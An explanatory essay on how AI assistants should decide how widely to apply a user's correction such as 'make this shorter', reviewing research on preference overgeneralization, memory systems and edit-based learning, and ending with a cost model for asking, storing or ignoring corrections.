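Wu and colleagues told the models which numbers were advice and warned them that advice might be dishonest. So the game shows that two models, both now old, could use the difference, but not that they could detect it. In another experiment, models judged recommendations from people with different motives, such as a friend or a stranger who would earn a bonus. The judgments of models that didn't reason at length before answering closely matched people's (correlations above 0.9). But when the models judged products from real sponsored segments in YouTube videos, their answers hardly matched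 what a rational listener would conclude (correlations below 0.2). Reminding them to consider the speaker's intentions and incentives helped.

Most of what an assistant in an office hears will not be addressed to it. Suppose a woman tells her colleague that she can't stand long emails. The assistant could treat this as a sign of what she might like but not as a request, the way a host might treat a guest's empty glass. The remark may be franker than what she would tell the assistant directly, because she has no reason to be tactful about its drafts when she isn't talking to it. But she gave no thought to what it might conclude, and she may have meant only the email she had just read.

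## How far an assistant should generalize a correction

Suppose the woman who can't stand long emails reads a letter her assistant drafted to a supplier, and types "make this shorter". She is plainly addressing the assistant, and it can tell what to do with the letter. But it will draft another one tomorrow, and she may have meant only this letter, all letters to suppliers, or everything it writes for her.

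These readings partly match the ways a lesson for a child can be general. An assistant that shortens all letters to suppliers treats the correction as applying to a kind of letter, and one that still does so next year treats it as lasting. A developer who trains a model on her corrections and then gives the model to everyone assumes that other people share her taste.

But babies and assistants need different defaults. When an adult makes a toy rattle for a baby, he needs some explanation of why she did it, and he can explain it as a general lesson. When the woman typed "make this shorter", her long letter already explained why, much as the blanket could explain why another woman used her forehead. Most orders people give assistants are probably like this, because people want a job done. An assistant that made the genericity assumption would therefore often be wrong, as babies are in the hiding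 game.

A user who wants a correction to apply more widely can say "always" or "from now on". Her reasons can also show how widely it applies. If she asks for a shorter letter because the supplier never reads past the first paragraph, she probably wants every letter to him to be short, but not letters to anyone else. *MindMemOS* (2026) describes a memory system for AI agents that sorts corrections into "task-temporary", "scenario-specific" and "long-term". The system has to infer the category when the user addresses the correction only to the agent doing the work.

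### Teaching a model where a correction stops

Models can overextend a correction even when the user states its limits. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, studied instructions such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." Models with such an instruction in their prompt often followed it where it didn't apply.

In their method, called C3PO, GPT-4 takes one instruction and writes some requests to which it applies and others that look similar but fall outside its scope. If the instruction is to answer Python coding questions with code alone, a request outside its scope asks whether Python or Julia is more popular for a certain kind of work. The researchers add unrelated requests from an existing collection. The model being trained answers every request without seeing the instruction, then revises its answers to the requests where the instruction applies. The researchers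 train it to prefer the revised answers for those requests and to keep its original answers for the rest.

They tested 100 instructions on Mistral-7B, a small, openly available model. One score, from −1 to 1, measures how much the model improved at following an instruction where it applied. The other, from 0 to 1, measures how much the model's behavior changed where the instruction didn't apply, so lower is better.

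| Method | Followed where it applied | Changed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| The same, but the model first reasons about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Training only on requests where it applies | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Having the model reason before answering made it more cautious everywhere, including where the user wanted the change. C3PO did slightly worse on the first score but much better on the second. Training without requests outside the instruction's scope led to poor results on both, so the model seems to need examples of requests a correction doesn't cover.

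GPT-4 wrote the practice requests and also judged most of the answers, so its misunderstandings of what a user meant could go undetected in the scores. The researchers also chose only instructions that apply in some contexts and not others, and these often state their limits. "Make this shorter" doesn't, so GPT-4 would have had to guess when it applies.

### Using a preference only where it belongs

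Larger, more recent models still have this problem. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested eight of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Each test pairs two situations in which the user has the same preference and makes the same request, but the preference should guide the answer in only one. In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market counter. Her wristband has enough credit for hand-poured coffee in one situation, but only enough for the self-service urn in the other.

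When the models chose from four ready-made replies, the best model, Claude Opus 5, chose suitable replies for both situations in 66 percent of the 1,227 pairs. When the models wrote their own answers, both answers were suitable in only 3.6 to 18.3 percent of pairs, depending on the model. In 71 to 92 percent of pairs, the model followed the preference in both situations. A stricter prompt raised GPT-6 Astra's share of pairs with two suitable answers only from 17.9 to 26.8 percent. Retrieving memories by topic wouldn't solve the problem either, since the request is about coffee in both situations.

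These figures may make the models look worse than users would find them. Claude Opus 5 told the user with too little credit to skip the urn and get coffee at another shop later. Lu and colleagues count this as a failure, but someone who drinks only hand-poured coffee might agree with the advice. Lu and colleagues also left out pairs in which the model hedged, for example by suggesting one drink if the user was alone and another if she had company, which is often sensible when the assistant doesn't know which is true. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) comes closer to real use, because it collected people's judgments about memories from their own ChatGPT conversations. But it tested only how well a model could predict those judgments, and didn't train an assistant on them.

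*BenchPreS* (2026) found a similar pattern in formal communication. Models that applied more of a user's preferences where they belonged also applied more of them where they didn't, as if the models could only adjust how strongly they followed preferences overall.

Assistants also make the opposite mistake and drop corrections that should last. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) built 19 test tasks from real coding sessions in which an agent had acted against a user's correction. Agents did what the user had wanted in 31.6 percent of checks without any reminder, 42.5 percent with Mem0 (a system that retrieves past corrections), and 55 percent with all the rules in their prompt. The figure was 70.1 percent when each rule came with a statement of where it applied and a way to check the agent's work against it.

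Zhou and colleagues' own system first decides whether a correction should apply beyond the current task, and where it applies. It doesn't store instructions meant for a single task, and it keeps a rule inactive if its scope is unclear. The user's current instructions take precedence over anything it has learned. In tests with simulated users and three different models, it violated fewer preferences than any system they compared it with.

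### Edits that nobody meant as lessons

The woman might cut two paragraphs from the letter herself without typing anything. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, built a system that learns from changes like this. A language model compares its draft with the edited version and writes a short description of a preference that would explain the changes, such as "bullet points". The system stores this description with a record of the document. When it writes something new, it finds the most similar earlier documents and follows the preferences it inferred from them.

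In each experiment, GPT-4 drafted 200 summaries or emails. A second copy of GPT-4 played a user with a different hidden preference for each type of document. For example, this user wanted news articles retold as stories for young children and Wikipedia pages in bullet points. The table shows the total number of words or parts of words that the simulated user inserted, deleted or replaced.

| What the system used | Summaries | Emails |
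|---|---|---|
| No preferences | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference for everything, inferred from all edits so far | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Preferences inferred from the five most similar documents | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| The true preferences | 6,573 | 1,851 |

Learning preferences from similar documents reduced editing by about a third for summaries and two thirds for emails. For summaries, applying a single preference to every document was worse than learning nothing. Gao and colleagues suggest that following a wrong preference can move a draft further from what the user wants than following none. Overgeneralizing was bound to do badly in this experiment because the simulated user's tastes differed so much between types of document. It would do much less harm for somebody who likes everything short.

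The simulated user also edited only to satisfy a hidden preference, so every edit was evidence of one. Real users edit for other reasons too. They correct a date, add something they have just heard, or soften a sentence to a supplier who has been ill. A system that looks for a preference behind every edit will store preferences the user doesn't have.

Conversations contain similar clues, such as a user rephrasing a question after a poor answer. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for them in two large collections of chat logs. They tested whether a model improves when it is trained on the content of feedback, such as a user wanting clarification, as well as on whether the feedback was positive or negative. Training on the content helped with short, human-written test questions, but not with longer and more complex ones. Perhaps what one user wanted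 clarified doesn't predict well what others will want.

### What ChatGPT remembers

ChatGPT's memory once distinguished fairly clearly between what a user asked it to remember and what it inferred. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes saved memories as details the user has "explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember". A separate setting lets ChatGPT draw on past chats, so if someone once said she liked Thai food, it may consider that when she asks what to have for lunch.

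The line is now less clear. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, saved memories can also include useful context that ChatGPT saves itself. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a newer system that combines information from past chats in the background, without waiting for the user to say "remember". It is meant to detect when information expires, so that a user's trip to Singapore in July becomes a past trip in August. That helps with temporary corrections, but it doesn't identify which kinds of letter a correction was about.

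According to OpenAI's own figures, cited in Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, ChatGPT's success at following preferences rose from 55.3 percent in 2025 to 71.3 percent in 2026. OpenAI's example of a test is whether ChatGPT suggests vegetarian meals to a vegetarian. It would be just as useful to know whether ChatGPT suggests only vegetarian meals when that person is ordering for a colleague who eats meat.

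Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but OpenAI says the summary may be incomplete. ChatGPT can also list the sources of a personalized answer, though the list may not include everything that shaped it. If a user selects "Don't mention this again", ChatGPT refers to the information less but doesn't delete it from its source. To remove a saved memory fully, the user has to delete the memory and the chat where she first mentioned it. In *Restore “Reference Chat History” Toggle When Using Saved Memories*, a post on OpenAI's forum, one user wants ChatGPT to use saved memories but not past chats, and complains that the setting for this has disappeared. This is only one person's experience, but it shows that some users care about the difference between what they asked ChatGPT to remember and what it picked up from their chats.

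### People who know that a system is learning

The line between a lesson and incidental behavior also shifts once people know that a system learns from what they do. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) studied how 657 people used a music player the researchers had built. Everyone heard randomly chosen songs in two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, the researchers told some people that the algorithm would now give more weight to their likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song, and told the rest nothing new.

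People who thought the algorithm tracked their likes and dislikes used the like and dislike buttons on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 among those who thought it tracked their listening time. The second group also used the buttons less than people who were told nothing new, although their instructions didn't mention buttons, so they weren't simply doing what the researchers seemed to want. People who expected personal recommendations at the end used the buttons more and moved through the songs faster than people who didn't. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they tried to steer recommendations on real platforms. Some ignored songs they liked so they wouldn't get too many similar ones.

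When a listener presses "like" on a song to get similar ones, she is partly communicating, like a guest who waves an empty glass at the host. If she skips a song she enjoys, she is closer to Grice's man with the handkerchief, since she is planting evidence for the algorithm to find.

An assistant that learns from edits can expect both. Once the woman knows it is learning from her, she may try to teach it by rewriting a sentence she would otherwise have let pass. Or she may make a one-off change in another program so that the assistant doesn't learn from it. Her edits then mix doing and showing, so neither the literal nor the pedagogic assumption fits all of them.

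The music player didn't choose songs to suit anyone during either session, so people were responding only to what they believed about it. To interpret an edit, an assistant therefore needs to know what the user thinks it will do with the edit. This is easiest to know if the developer tells users plainly how the assistant learns.

### What to do with "make this shorter"

The assistant has to shorten the letter in any case, but it has several options for what to do about later ones:

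| What the assistant does | If she meant only this letter | If she meant it to last |
|---|---|---|
| Asks her | She answers an unnecessary question | She answers once |
| Changes only this letter | No cost | She has to repeat herself |
| Stores the correction and tells her | She has to notice and delete it | No cost |
| Stores it silently | Later letters are too short, and she may not know why | No cost |

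Suppose, with invented numbers, that if the assistant forgets a correction she meant to last, she spends 30 seconds repeating herself before she thinks to say "always". If it asks whether to keep the correction, answering takes her five seconds. If it silently stores a correction she meant for one letter, she loses ten minutes lengthening later letters before she works out what is wrong. If it tells her it has stored the correction, nine times out of ten she deletes the entry in ten seconds. Otherwise she overlooks the message and loses the ten minutes.

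If *p* is the probability that she meant the correction to last, changing only this letter takes an average of 30*p* seconds of her time, asking takes 5, storing the correction and telling her takes 69(1 − *p*), and storing it silently takes 600(1 − *p*). Changing only this letter is therefore best if *p* is below 1/6, asking is best from there up to about 0.93, and storing the correction and telling her is best above that. Storing it silently is never better than telling her, unless reading the notices takes her a lot of time.

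If one in ten users who say "make this shorter" about a letter wants all later letters short too, the assistant should at first shorten only that letter. Suppose a user then makes the same request about the next letter. If users who want all their letters short would repeat the request nine times out of ten, and other users one time in five, the probability that she wants this rises from 0.1 to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.18), or about 0.33. The assistant should then ask her whether she does. Asking after every correction would keep interrupting her, and she might start to answer without reading the question.

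These calculations assume that the whole burden falls on the user, but some of it falls on people who never see the assistant's memory. A supplier who receives a letter without the delivery date he needs, for example, can't tell that the assistant left it out because of a correction to some other letter. The developer gains from silent storage, because the product seems to know its users without bothering them. An assistant that writes to other people should therefore be more reluctant to store a correction than it would be if only the user's time mattered.
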